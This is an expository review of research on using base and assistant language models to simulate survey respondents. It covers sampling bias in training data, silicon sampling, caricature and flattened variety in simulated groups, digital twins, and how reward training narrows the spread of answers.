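Authors count in a base model's training data in proportion to how much they write. WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, gives some idea of how large this effect can be. According to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), 34% of the conversations are about writing fiction, but the share drops to 7.1% if each user counts only once. A small number of enthusiasts account for most of the difference. WildChat is not a training corpus, but training corpora have the same weakness, because developers usually remove duplicate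 documents and leave in different documents by the same author.

Language skews the sample as well. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) compared 600 prompts from another large chat collection with estimates of the languages that internet users speak. English was the language of 76.3% of the prompts and 25.9% of the users. Chinese was the language of 1.8% of the prompts and 19.4% of the users, and Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian had one prompt each. These prompts also come from chat logs rather than pretraining text, but Durmus and colleagues confirm that the Anthropic model in GlobalOpinionQA was pretrained mostly on English.

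Some people's writing also never reaches a corpus. Many corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. According to the methodology of Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Common Crawl probably underrepresents sites with a paywall or a login. That would leave out a lot of the everyday political argument that happens in private groups and messages.

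A growing share of the pages that do get in is written wholly or partly by AI. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl and estimated that 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that an AI had written or edited. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has risen by 8.1 points a year since then. The Pew study, by Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), gives a lower figure of 10% for English pages in July 2026, but over a third for pages published since ChatGPT came out.

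Both teams used the same detector, Open Pangram. Pew reported the share of pages it flagged, while Visokay and colleagues added a second detector for English pages and corrected for the pages that detectors miss or wrongly flag. That correction probably accounts for much of the gap between the two results, so Visokay and colleagues' higher figure depends on how well they estimated the detectors' errors. Pew looked only at English pages, but that can't explain its lower figure, because Visokay and colleagues found more AI text in English than in other languages.

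Where AI text appears on the web matters as much as how much of it there is if the goal is to model ordinary people. Visokay and colleagues ranked websites by how well other sites link to them. They found AI text on 11.6% of pages in the best-connected tier, which includes the Internet Archive and the European Union's site, and on 27.5% of pages in the least-connected tier, which includes hair salons, local clubs and personal sites. Corpus builders who use the least-connected sites to collect ordinary people's writing will now find many pages that a chatbot helped to write.

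Developers also add synthetic text on purpose. Between pretraining and post-training, many now run a stage called midtraining on a smaller and more specialised set of documents. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that these often include data in the form of instructions and answers. The developers of Olmo, an open model family, publish their data, and *Olmo 3* (2025) lists the sources of the base model's 100 billion midtraining tokens. About 5% came from Flan, a collection of instruction tasks, and another 1.1% from example answers made for post-training an assistant. The list also includes reasoning written by other models, such as Google's Gemini. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) counts 17 billion tokens of Flan in the midtraining pool for the previous generation, OLMo 2.

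Among other model families, *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) classes the base versions of Qwen-2.5 as exposed to instruction data, and those of Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1-8B as trained on prediction alone. Even a model in the second category may have been trained on plenty of chatbot output from the web. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) makes this point about Llama and Mistral, and treats OpenAI's older davinci-002 as a relatively clean example of a base model. Recent coding models such as GLM-5 are the furthest from a clean base model. According to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), their developers add hundreds of billions of tokens of midtraining before post-training begins, much of it about AI agents carrying out tasks.

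"Base model" in a 2026 paper may not mean what it meant for GPT-3. The mixture of authors that recent base models learn includes a prolific new one, the AI assistant, and a lettered question with no other context should raise that author's weight. Results from GPT-3 and davinci-002 may therefore be a better guide to what prediction on human text produces, but less useful for anticipating what a researcher will get from a base model downloaded today.

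### GPT-3 as a sample of American voters

If the wrong people wrote the training text, one remedy is to stop asking the model for an overall average. Argyle, Busby and colleagues, in *Out of One, Many* (2023), ask it about one kind of person at a time and do the averaging themselves. Write V for a vote and B for a person's background. The model's overall prediction is

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) P(B)

with the sum running over every background. Here P(B) comes from whoever wrote the training text. Argyle and colleagues replace it with the backgrounds of real respondents to a nationally representative survey, and keep only P(V | B) from the model. They call this silicon sampling.

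Drivers write 70% of the posts on the town forum from the previous section, and predicted support for the car park was 62%. If drivers are only 40% of the residents, the corrected figure is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 44%. The correction works only if drivers who post support the car park at the same rate as drivers who don't, because the 80% figure for drivers comes from the posts.

The method thus depends on the conditional part being right, which Argyle and colleagues call algorithmic fidelity. They set four criteria for it. People should be unable to tell the model's answers from human ones. They should also be able to work out from an answer what kind of person gave it. The answer should follow naturally from the background in the prompt, in content and in tone. And the relations between ideas, demographics and behaviour in the model's answers should match those in human data. Argyle and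 colleagues set no pass mark for any of these. They ask for repeated support across datasets and groups within a given subject, so fidelity on US elections would not carry over to, say, attitudes to medicine.

Researchers tested GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter base model that OpenAI released in 2020. For each survey respondent, they wrote a short first-person backstory based on that person's answers and had GPT-3 continue it.

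In the first study, GPT-3 listed four words to describe Republicans and four to describe Democrats, as people had done in an earlier survey. The researchers then showed 7,675 human and GPT-3 lists to 2,873 people without revealing which were which. These readers judged 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's to be human, and rated the two sets as about equally extreme. They were somewhat worse at guessing the party of the person GPT-3 was imitating than the party of a human writer. They guessed correctly for 52.2% of GPT-3's lists and 59.5% of the human ones, where chance is 33%.

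People usually cite the second study. Its backstories gave up to ten facts about a respondent to the American National Election Studies, including race, age, party, ideology and churchgoing. Each ended with "In 2016, I voted for" (or the equivalent for 2012 or 2020), and the researchers compared the probabilities GPT-3 assigned to the two candidates' names. To compare GPT-3 with each respondent, they counted the more probable candidate as the predicted vote.

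| | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican share, survey respondents | 40.4% | 47.7% | 41.2% |
| Republican share, GPT-3 (average probability) | 39.1% | 43.2% | 47.2% |
| Same vote, all respondents | 85% | 87% | 89% |
| Same vote, strong partisans | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Same vote, weak partisans | 74% | 74% | 82% |
| Same vote, pure independents | 59% | 62% | 53% |

The tetrachoric correlations between the two sets of votes were 0.90, 0.92 and 0.94. A tetrachoric correlation estimates how closely two underlying leanings agree when we see only a yes or no from each. The 2020 result is the most striking because GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, before the election.

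Still, most of the agreement comes from easy cases. The backstory states the person's party and ideology, and anybody who follows American politics could guess how a strong Republican votes. For pure independents, whose party doesn't help predict their vote, GPT-3 agreed with the respondent 53% of the time in 2020, and the correlation was 0.02. Argyle and colleagues fairly reply that political scientists find independents hard to predict too, but we still learn little from the study about the cases where we'd most want a simulation. Even with high agreement on individuals, GPT-3's estimate of Trump's share in 2020 was off by six points, which is a twelve-point error in the margin.

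The third study gave GPT-3 a respondent's real answers to 11 questions from the 2016 survey, laid out as an interview, and had it predict the answer to a twelfth. The researchers repeated this for different questions and measured the association between each pair of items using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. The average difference between the human values and GPT-3's was 0.026. Items that were weakly related in people's answers were also weakly related in GPT-3's. This is better evidence than the vote totals, because a model that exaggerated every link between party and opinion would not match the human values. But each prediction relied on 11 real answers from the same respondent, so the study shows that GPT-3 can fill a gap in a real person's questionnaire, which is easier than inventing a whole respondent with consistent answers.

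The prompts explain at least part of why GPT-3 did so well here when base models gave such uninformative answers to the census questions. A backstory specifies most of who is answering, which a bare question leaves open. In the voting study, the model also completed a sentence with a name, so a bias towards the letter A could not affect its answer. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried the prompt style of Argyle and colleagues and found that it made no difference to their conclusions, but they were asking for the model's default answers, without giving it a respondent to imitate. Their later paper therefore refuted the reading of default answers as somebody's opinions, but did not refute the results with backstories.

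### Anthology against shorter prompts

Anthology replaces the short list of demographic facts with a life story written by a base model and matched to a real respondent. Moon and colleagues tested it in 2024 on six to eight questions from each of three waves of Pew's panel, which covered food and medicine (wave 34), politics (wave 92) and AI (wave 99). They compared it with stating the same demographics either in a few sentences of biography or as a list of questions and answers.

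The researchers used three measures. The first is the average Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and people's on each question. The second, which they call consistency, computes the correlation between every pair of questions, for people and for the model, and takes the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Lower is better for both. The third, Cronbach's alpha, measures how strongly the answers in a set correlate with one another. It doesn't compare the model's answers with people's, and the table below omits it. To see how low the first two measures could reasonably go, the researchers also split the human respondents into random halves and compared them.

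| Model and prompt | Distance, waves 34 / 92 / 99 | Consistency gap, waves 34 / 92 / 99 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, biography | 0.254 / 0.348 / 0.296 | 1.107 / 1.073 / 0.809 |
| Llama 3 70B, question list | 0.238 / 0.371 / 0.327 | 1.183 / 1.032 / 0.767 |
| Llama 3 70B, Anthology | 0.227 / 0.313 / 0.288 | 1.070 / 0.973 / 0.765 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, biography | 0.260 / 0.359 / 0.237 | 1.075 / 0.851 / 1.092 |
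| Mixtral 8x22B, question list | 0.347 / 0.429 / 0.395 | 1.008 / 0.911 / 1.086 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, Anthology | 0.247 / 0.392 / 0.320 | 0.851 / 0.981 / 0.951 |
| One half of the people against the other | 0.057 / 0.091 / 0.081 | 0.418 / 0.411 / 0.327 |

The Anthology rows use greedy matching. With Llama 3, Anthology beat both shorter prompts on distance and consistency in all three waves, though often not by much. Its distance was 3% to 10% lower than the better short prompt's. The paper's headline improvements of up to 18% and 27% come from comparing well-matched stories with randomly matched ones. With Mixtral the results were mixed, and a plain biography came closer to people's answers than Anthology did in two of the three waves. Moon and colleagues write that Anthology consistently outperforms the other methods, which is more than their table supports.

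The bottom row shows that, with Llama 3 and Anthology, the distance from the public was still three and a half to four times the distance between two random halves of the public.

A method with a low distance can also have poor consistency. On wave 99, Mixtral had its lowest distance (0.215) with stories that an assistant model had written to fit a list of demographics. The same prompts gave the worst consistency gap (1.422). The simulated respondents got the totals for each question about right, but their answers to different questions didn't go together the way real people's do. A researcher who checked only the totals would have picked the worst method for studying how opinions are connected.

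Older people remained the hardest to match. On wave 34, Llama 3 with Anthology had a distance of 0.200 for people aged 18 to 49, 0.242 for those aged 50 to 64, and 0.303 for those 65 and over. Santurkar and colleagues had found the same weakness, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues attributed to older people's answers being less evenly spread. If giving the model a life story made its answers less uniform, it should have reduced that problem, but the gap remains. This could be because older people write less of the web or because their answers are further from the model's default, and these figures are not enough to tell which.

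Overall, conditioned base models get the broad direction of group differences right but miss the exact shares by several times the sampling error. All of these results are for models from 2024 or earlier, and the next section covers a 2026 test against Pew data.

### From letters to prose

People mostly use language models to write text and rarely to fill in questionnaires. A match between a model's multiple-choice letters and people's survey answers covers only one token of the model's output.

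Suppose 15% of the town answers "never" to the library question, most of them because they think library staff deserve their Sundays off. A model could also answer "never" 15% of the time, but complain about taxes in every essay it writes defending that answer. This wouldn't change its survey score, but the essays would misrepresent most of the people who hold the view.

Something similar happened in GlobalOpinionQA. When the prompt asked how a Russian would answer the question about unmarried sex, the model added an explanation about traditional family values and Orthodox morality, as though most Russians shared one outlook. The answer letter was also wrong, but correcting its probability to 31% would not by itself have made the model give the reasons that the 31% would give, or reflect the 42% of Russians who find such sex acceptable.

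Longer text also gives a model more chances to differ from people in ways unrelated to opinion. *How Large Language Models play humans in online conversations* (2025) compared real Reddit comments about the 2016 US election with simulated ones. When the researchers mapped the comments by similarity of content, the real and simulated ones formed clearly separate clusters, whatever the prompt. They differed more in two- and three-word phrases than in single words. Readers judged GPT-3's four-word lists to be human-written about as often as real lists, but four words leave little room for such differences.

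Santurkar and colleagues leave open whether their multiple-choice results would carry over to conversation. There is some evidence that such results don't carry over for instruction-tuned models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which the most probable letter often differed from the answer the model then wrote out. A multiple-choice test could therefore overstate or understate how well a model's writing reproduces opinion. For example, a base model that spreads its probability evenly over A, B and C may still write forum posts in which the town's views appear in about the right proportions, and its letter probabilities wouldn't show this.

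A good match shows that the model has learned how common each opinion is among different kinds of people, and can use those frequencies when the context identifies the speaker. GPT-3, for example, reproduced the link between churchgoing and voting, so it must have learned that link. A model should use the same frequencies when it writes an essay as a simulated voter and reaches the words "so I voted for" at the end. By then, however, the context includes several paragraphs that the model wrote itself, and they may suggest a different speaker from the one in the prompt.

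## When do simulated groups become caricatures or lose their variety?

A simulation can match a survey's totals and still misrepresent the people surveyed. It may exaggerate how a group differs from others, leave out disagreements among its members, or replace their own views with what outsiders suppose they think.

Suppose ten people in the library town, five of them parents, rate Sunday opening from 0 (strongly against) to 10 (strongly in favour). Three invented simulations try to reproduce their ratings:

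| | Parents | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | 3, 6, 8, 8, 10 (average 7) | 0, 3, 5, 7, 10 (average 5) |
| Exaggerated | 7, 9, 9, 10, 10 (average 9) | 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 (average 3) |
| Flattened | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 (average 7) | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 (average 5) |
| Outsiders' version | 3, 6, 8, 8, 10 (average 7) | 0, 3, 5, 7, 10 (average 5) |

The town's average is 6 in every row, so all three simulations would pass a check on the overall result. The exaggerated simulation passes only because its errors cancel out. It makes parents too keen and everyone else too hostile, so the gap between them grows from 2 points to 6. The flattened simulation gets both groups' averages right but leaves out the parent who gave a 3 and the non-parent who gave a 10.

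In the outsiders' version, every rating is correct but the reasons are wrong. The real parents might want a quiet table for homework, while the simulated ones ask for an hour's peace from their children, which is what people without children imagine parents want.

### When the label takes over the reply

In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) proposed a test for caricature in open-ended text. They define a caricature as a portrayal that makes its subject recognisable and exaggerates the features that identify it. They therefore test separately for individuation (whether we can tell a persona's replies from anyone else's) and exaggeration.

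The experiments used GPT-4, an assistant model. Some prompts described a certain kind of person posting a comment on a topic to an online forum, and others set up an interview. The 15 personas included "person" with no further description, and GPT-4 wrote 100 replies for each combination of persona and topic.

The individuation test compares a persona's replies with those of the plain "person" on the same topic. Software converts each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A classifier learns to separate the two sets using 80% of the replies, then predicts the source of the rest. If it does no better than chance, the persona made no detectable difference and can't be a caricature. The classifier beat chance for every persona, and its average accuracy in the interviews was above 95% for each one.

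Real groups do write different things, so high accuracy isn't a fault in itself, but it can also result from flattening. Cheng and colleagues note that the interview replies varied less than the forum ones, which made them easier to tell apart. In the table above, one rating is likewise enough to identify a parent in the flattened simulation, but among the real people a 3 or a 10 could come from anyone.

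To measure exaggeration, the researchers also had GPT-4 write as each persona with no topic given. They found the words that distinguish this text from a plain person's comments on the topic, and used the embeddings of sentences containing those words to define a scale from "about the topic" to "about the persona". Each set of replies gets a position on that scale, which they convert to a score:

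exaggeration = (persona on topic − person on topic) / (persona with no topic − person on topic)

A score of 0 means the replies are no more about the persona than an unlabelled person's would be, and a score of 1 means they are as much about the persona as if there had been no topic. For example, if the position is 0.10 for the persona on the topic, −0.20 for the unlabelled person and 0.30 for the persona with no topic, the score is (0.10 + 0.20) / (0.30 + 0.20), or 0.6.

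On the forum, the nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle-Eastern and conservative personas had the highest average scores. In the interviews, an 80-year-old replaced the Black persona in the top five. The male and female personas had the lowest scores. The worst topics were broad and uncontroversial. Health was the worst, followed by philosophy and religion, education and communications, relationships, and finance and business. The scores fell as the researchers made the health topic more specific.

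One of their examples is a forum comment on computers and electronics. GPT-4 wrote about computers when simulating a person with no specified identity, but about identity when simulating a nonbinary person. A topic as broad as "computers" gives a model little to write about apart from the persona. And in ordinary text, when someone mentions that a commenter on computers is nonbinary, it's usually because that matters to what comes next.

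The test's main weakness is that it uses no human replies. Some nonbinary people bring up their identity when they write about computers, and the score can't show whether a simulation does so too often. The test also misses stereotypes in replies that stay on topic. GPT-4's simulated women wrote happily about their new vacuum cleaners, but "woman" still had one of the lowest scores.

### Members' views and outsiders' guesses

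Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) recruited 3,200 people in the United States for *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, which covers 16 identities based on race, gender, race and gender together, age, and disability. For each identity, they collected 100 answers from members, 100 from non-members answering as if they were members, and 100 from each of four models. The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Llama-2-Chat 7B and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored 7B, none of which is a base model.

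They then removed words that gave away the identity, such as "woman", and checked whether the models' answers were closer to the members' answers or the outsiders'. They used six measures, based on shared words, embeddings and ratings on a five-point scale. With four models, that makes 24 comparisons per identity for each question.

When asked what it is like to be such a person in America today, the models were significantly closer to the outsiders in 23 of the 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. Two political questions gave another 48 comparisons for each identity. The models were closer to the outsiders in 32 of these for non-binary people, 27 each for people with impaired vision and Generation Z, and 26 for women, but only 15 for White people. The effect disappeared on narrower tasks, such as judging whether a message was toxic.

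When GPT-4 was asked to answer a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it said it could not fully see the images of crowds at the border. A sighted person imagining a blind person's politics might well start with blindness too. Wang and colleagues compare such simulations to studies that blindfold sighted people to learn what blindness is like.

White people had the worst result on the first question, which may seem odd. The researchers' explanation is that outsiders write much of the text that names a group. White people seldom mention being White, while others often write about non-binary people and people with impaired vision. This explanation depends on what the training text contains, so it should apply to base models too, though the experiment can't confirm that.

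The counts overstate the evidence because the six measures all score the same answers. For many identities, members and outsiders also didn't differ significantly, so it may not mean much that the simulated answers were closer to the outsiders'.

A supplementary result addresses the weakness in CoMPosT. The models' answers differed more between identities than the outsiders' imitations did, so the models exaggerated group differences even compared with people who were guessing. For instance, when Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 reply to a friend's social media post, it opened with "Hey girl!" or "Oh, honey" as a Black woman and "Hey buddy" as a White man.

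The researchers partly remedied this by replacing labels with names that are distinctive of a group, such as Darnell Pierre for a Black man. On the questions about experience and politics, this often moved the answers for Black men and women closer to what members of those groups wrote, though not all the way. Llama-2's simulated Black men were an exception, and names helped less with White people. In the multiple-choice tests by Lutz and colleagues, names didn't bring the best model closer to the survey answers, so they may improve how a simulated person writes without improving which answer the person picks. They also can't help with identities that a name doesn't reveal, such as having impaired vision.

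### Too little disagreement within a group

Wang and colleagues used the same answers to measure variety within each group. They looked at how many of a reply's words and two-word phrases were rare in the other 99 replies, the average distance between the replies' embeddings, how much the embeddings varied in total, and how many of the five possible ratings appeared. On nearly every measure, all four models' answers were less varied than those of the groups' real members. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 tended to use only three of the five ratings. The simulated non-binary people often complained that others ignored their pronouns, as if they all used the same ones, while one real participant used both "he" and "they".

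Raising the temperature, a setting that gives unlikely tokens a better chance of being chosen, did not fix GPT-4's lack of variety. At a temperature of 1, the software draws tokens using the model's own probabilities. At 1.4, GPT-4 used as many unusual words as people did, but only because it had begun to write nonsense, and it still fell short on the other three measures.

In a separate test, Wang and colleagues gave models short personas with random personal details and no demographic labels, such as someone who has a cat named George and likes chicken and rice. For three of the four models, these personas produced the widest range of responses, wider than race, gender or age did. For Wizard Vicuna, star signs and personality types did well. The test measured only the number of distinct responses, so it doesn't show that the range resembled any real group's.

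Wang and colleagues attribute the flattening to the log loss, which they say rewards likely answers at the expense of variety, but a model that minimises the log loss is as varied as the authors it learned from. Their experiment can't show whether the log loss is responsible, because all four models had further training after pretraining. Even Wizard Vicuna, which they included as an unaligned model, is a version of Llama trained on example answers from which the moralising ones had been removed.

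Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, found an extreme case of missing variety. One of the well-known experiments they reran tested the wisdom of crowds, the finding that people's guesses about an obscure quantity can vary widely while their average is close to the truth. The prompts identified each simulated participant by a title and surname, such as "Ms. Olson". With ChatGPT, GPT-4 and other recent models, most participants gave exactly the right answer, such as 660 °C for the melting point of aluminium. The simulated crowd was more accurate than a real one, but it lacked the individual errors that the experiment is meant to study.

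Aher and colleagues call this hyper-accuracy distortion. Earlier GPT models didn't seem to have it, and the researchers suspect that training for truthfulness causes it. But the models they compared also differed in size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. The same problem appeared in fiction when they asked GPT-4 for a story about a five-year-old who wonders how long it would take to drive to the moon. The girl divides 238,900 miles by 60 miles an hour, partly on her fingers and toes, and correctly gets 3,982 hours.

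Missing variety can also mislead people who care only about averages. In *Synthetic replacements for human survey data*, Bisbee and colleagues (2024) had the assistant model ChatGPT take on personas based on real respondents to the American National Election Studies and rate how warmly each persona felt towards various social groups. *AI-generated survey data*, an online research summary, reports that ChatGPT's averages fell within one standard deviation of the survey's, which is a loose test, but that its answers varied far less than people's.

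Simulated answers that vary too little can mislead researchers who use them to decide how many real people an experiment needs. A common rule of thumb is 16σ²/δ² people per group, where σ is the standard deviation of the answers and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. Suppose that difference is 4 points on a 100-point scale. If the real standard deviation is 24, the experiment needs 576 people per group. If the simulated standard deviation is 8, the formula gives only 64, and an experiment that small would probably miss the effect. According to the summary, ChatGPT's answers led to similar underestimates, roughly tenfold.

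The links between people's characteristics and their feelings were often wrong too. Regression coefficients estimate how a feeling changes with something like age or party, and 48% of them differed significantly from those in the real survey. Of those that differed, 32% had the opposite sign, which is about 15% of all the coefficients. Bisbee and colleagues also found that the same prompt gave significantly different results over a three-month period, so a correction that works at one time might not work a few months later.

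### Group differences in the 2026 surveys

The Pew Research Center tested synthetic respondents called digital twins against public opinion. Each twin is a model that answers as a particular real person after reading information about that person. In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), Aaron Smith and five colleagues report that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. The project's overview, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), adds that the errors were especially large for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

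A model that leans too far towards each group's most common answer makes each group look more unanimous than it is. This can exaggerate differences between groups or erase them, depending on whether the groups have the same most common answer. Suppose 60% of parents and 40% of everyone else want a new playground. A model that always gives each group's most common answer will report 100% and 0%, turning a gap of 20 points into one of 100. Now suppose 95% of parents and 70% of everyone else want the library to stay free. The same model will report 100% for both groups, erasing a real gap of 25 points.

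That would fit the findings of *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026), though the study does not establish the cause. Ratto gave personas to three leading models and compared their answers with ten surveys from the United States and Canada, on topics from health and crime to technology and values. Depending on the topic, the models either compressed or exaggerated the differences between groups, and they rarely identified which groups differed most. They were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no job, and for racial and ethnic minorities. Leading models are now nearly always assistants, so Ratto's results tell us little about base models, and Pew's probably do too.

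Ratto's most damaging result is that the models' answers for each group were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer. A model can fail that test even if it gets the direction of each group's difference right. In the ratings at the start of this section, parents average 7 and the town averages 6, so using the town's average for parents is wrong by 1 point. The exaggerated simulation gives parents 9, which is wrong by 2. As long as the overall average is right, a simulation that more than doubles a group's distance from that average is less accurate for that group than the average itself.

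The survey average isn't a demanding standard, either. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) rates an estimate by how many real members of a group a pollster would have to question to match its accuracy. On a set of new polls, using the overall result as the estimate for Democrats, Republicans and independents was worth 11 respondents per group. Some smaller open models scored 3 to 9 even when given the overall result, so repeating it would have been more accurate. Two larger open models scored 14 and 20. The overall result was worth 36 respondents on the older General Social Survey, perhaps because groups there differ less from the whole or the questions suit the method better.

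Other recent work contradicts Pew on the direction of the error. *Necessary for What?* (2026), an audit of models that answer surveys from people's demographic records, found that the models made groups look more alike than they are. They kept differences in circumstances but flattened or reversed differences in attitudes, most sharply for religious and ethnic groups. Ratto found almost the opposite about circumstances: models erased group differences in access to services and other lived experience. They also sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question. A pollster therefore can't fix the problem by shrinking every simulated gap by a fixed amount.

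A simulation can understate one difference between groups and exaggerate another on the same question. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) compared preregistered predictions with real residents' answers. One question asked how long people kept their windows open. The simulated respondents showed almost no difference between city and county residents (a coefficient of 0.07), but real city residents kept their windows open longer (0.41). The simulation also had Black residents keeping their windows open for less time than White residents (−0.41), when the real difference was small and in the other direction (0.11). On the whole, the simulation predicted which questions would divide people, and in which direction, for three of the four kinds of group tested, but it failed on political ideology. The simulated respondents also agreed with one another more than real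 people did.

Another test is to change one demographic detail and nothing else. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) reports that every demographic field given to the models affected their output, even where the human data showed no such effect. This is a problem for anyone using simulated people to check another system for bias, because the simulation adds demographic effects of its own.

### Does knowing more about each person help?

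If labels produce caricatures, a fuller description of each person might prevent them. Peng, Gui and colleagues tested this in 19 preregistered studies with 164 outcomes (*A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, 2025). They built each digital twin by giving GPT-4.1, an assistant model, one person's answers to 500 questions about personality, thinking, economic preferences and background. The person and the twin then answered the same new questions.

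The twins' accuracy was about 75%. Accuracy here is 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale, so even random answers scored 63%. In earlier work, people who answered questions twice matched themselves at 82%. Twins given only 14 demographic facts did about as well as those given all 500 answers.

The extra information helped the twins distinguish between people. On a measure of how little control people felt, the correlation between twins and people rose from 0.105 with demographics alone to 0.555 with the full set of answers, but accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907. When most people answer near the middle of a scale, a twin can be accurate by answering near the middle for everybody, so high accuracy is weak evidence that it can predict who is above or below average. Across all outcomes, the average correlation was still only about 0.2.

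The full twins varied more than those built from demographics, but their standard deviation was still smaller than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The extra detail did not improve estimates of the population's average, which were off by about a third of a standard deviation. Peng and colleagues equate that accuracy to polling about ten people. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics.

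*Answering the persona, not the person* (November 2026) measures how typical simulated people are. It estimates the answer to expect from someone with given characteristics, then measures how closely actual answers follow it. The correlation between expected and actual answers was 0.436 for real people, 0.586 for Gemini and 0.549 for GPT-5-mini, both assistant models. Simulated people were more predictable from their profiles than real people are. Their answers correlated only weakly with those of the individuals they were supposed to represent, at 0.279 for Gemini and 0.259 for GPT-5-mini. Comparing group averages could make either model look good, because individual departures from the pattern mostly cancel out.

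Peng and colleagues also listed five distortions, which *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024, later revised) uses to test a different kind of twin. Twins vary too little from one another, and their answers are closer to a demographic stereotype than to the person they simulate. They are more accurate for some groups than others, and they lean towards certain views, such as a favourable opinion of technology. They are also more knowledgeable and rational than people, like the simulated crowd that knew the melting point of aluminium.

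Giving the simulations longer self-reports, from surveys, interviews or both, reduced most of the distortions without removing them. Simulations with both sources agreed with the person more often than they agreed with a prediction from demographics alone, and their accuracy varied less by education, income and ideology. Excess rationality decreased only in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate. The method requires a long survey or interview with every person it simulates, so it can't supply the views of a group that nobody has questioned.

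## What does post-training do to the spread of answers?

Nearly all the simulations in the previous section ran on assistant models, so we can't yet say whether pretraining or post-training caused their lack of variety. We have good reason to suspect post-training, because a base model lowers its loss by giving each answer as often as people give it, and most post-training doesn't reward this.

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on example answers. This uses the same log loss as pretraining, so the model still learns how often people give each answer, but the people are now those who wrote the examples. In the reward training that usually follows, the model writes answers, a scoring system trained on people's ratings gives each one a reward, and training makes answers with high rewards more likely.

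### How a reward changes the shares

A model that pursued reward alone could drift into strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Write p₀(y) for the starting model's probability of answer y, r(y) for the reward, and β for the strength of the penalty. Training looks for the distribution p that maximises

E_p[r(y)] − β KL(p‖p₀)

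The first term is the average reward. The KL divergence in the second term is the average of log(p(y)/p₀(y)) over answers drawn from p, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. We can rewrite the whole expression as

β log Z − β KL(p‖p*), where p*(y) = p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

and Z is the number that makes the probabilities in p* add up to 1. Since Z doesn't depend on p, the best the model can do is bring the remaining divergence to zero, by setting p equal to p*. Ideal reward training thus multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r(y)/β) and rescales.

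*SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) draws on Korbak and colleagues (2022), who interpret this formula as Bayesian inference. The starting model is the prior, and the reward acts as evidence, as the complaint about the late bus did in the town forum example.

In the library example, 55% of people answer A (every Sunday), 30% B and 15% C. Suppose the starting model matches these shares, raters give A a reward 1 point higher than the others, and β is 0.5. Training multiplies A's odds by exp(2), or about 7.4, which raises its share from 55% to 90%. B falls to 7% and C to 3%.

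Half of the authors in the mixture are parents, who answer A 80% of the time, and the other half answer A 30% of the time. Reward training raises the weight on parents to 68%. It also makes both groups more likely to answer A, so parents now do so 97% of the time and everyone else 76%. Reward training can therefore change the speakers' opinions, while a prompt only changes who is likely to be speaking.

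A persona prompt therefore can't undo the training. If the reward for A was the same under such prompts, the trained model will answer A 76% of the time when asked to answer as a person without children, up from 30% before training. The gap between the two groups has shrunk from 50 points to 21.

Reward training also penalizes the model very little for dropping a minority view. If the model never answers C and rescales the probabilities of A and B to sum to 1, the penalty is 0.08, on a scale where A's advantage is 1. Under the log loss, by contrast, the penalty for ruling out C would be infinite. Hu and colleagues call pretraining "mass-covering" and reward training "mode-seeking" for this reason. In practice, training can stop well short of p*, so the formula predicts the direction of the change better than its size.

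### Raters who like the familiar

The spread can narrow even when raters consider all the answers equally good. Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that people tend to give higher ratings to familiar, predictable text, which they call typicality bias. Suppose the reward is an answer's quality, q(y), plus a bonus of α log p₀(y) for being the sort of thing the starting model would write. Putting this into the formula gives

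p*(y) ∝ p₀(y)^(1 + α/β) exp(q(y)/β)

so the bonus raises the starting probabilities to a power greater than 1. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the power is 3. With equal quality, the library shares become 0.55³, 0.30³ and 0.15³, which rescale to about 85%, 14% and 2%. For a one-token answer, this has the same effect as sampling from the starting model at a temperature of one third. It exaggerates whatever lead an answer already has, so a question that splits people exactly evenly would stay evenly split.

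A perfectly representative panel of raters wouldn't prevent this narrowing. Suppose the raters are the townspeople, and each one, shown two answers, votes for their own and abstains if it isn't there. A then beats B by 55 votes to 30. In the standard reward model, the difference in reward between two answers is the log of the odds that one beats the other, so each answer's reward is the log of its share. At a β of 0.5, the factor exp(r/β) is the share squared. Multiplying by the starting share cubes it, and the result is again 85/14/2. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) cites a general proof by Xiao and colleagues that training of this kind can cause "preference collapse" even with an ideal reward model.

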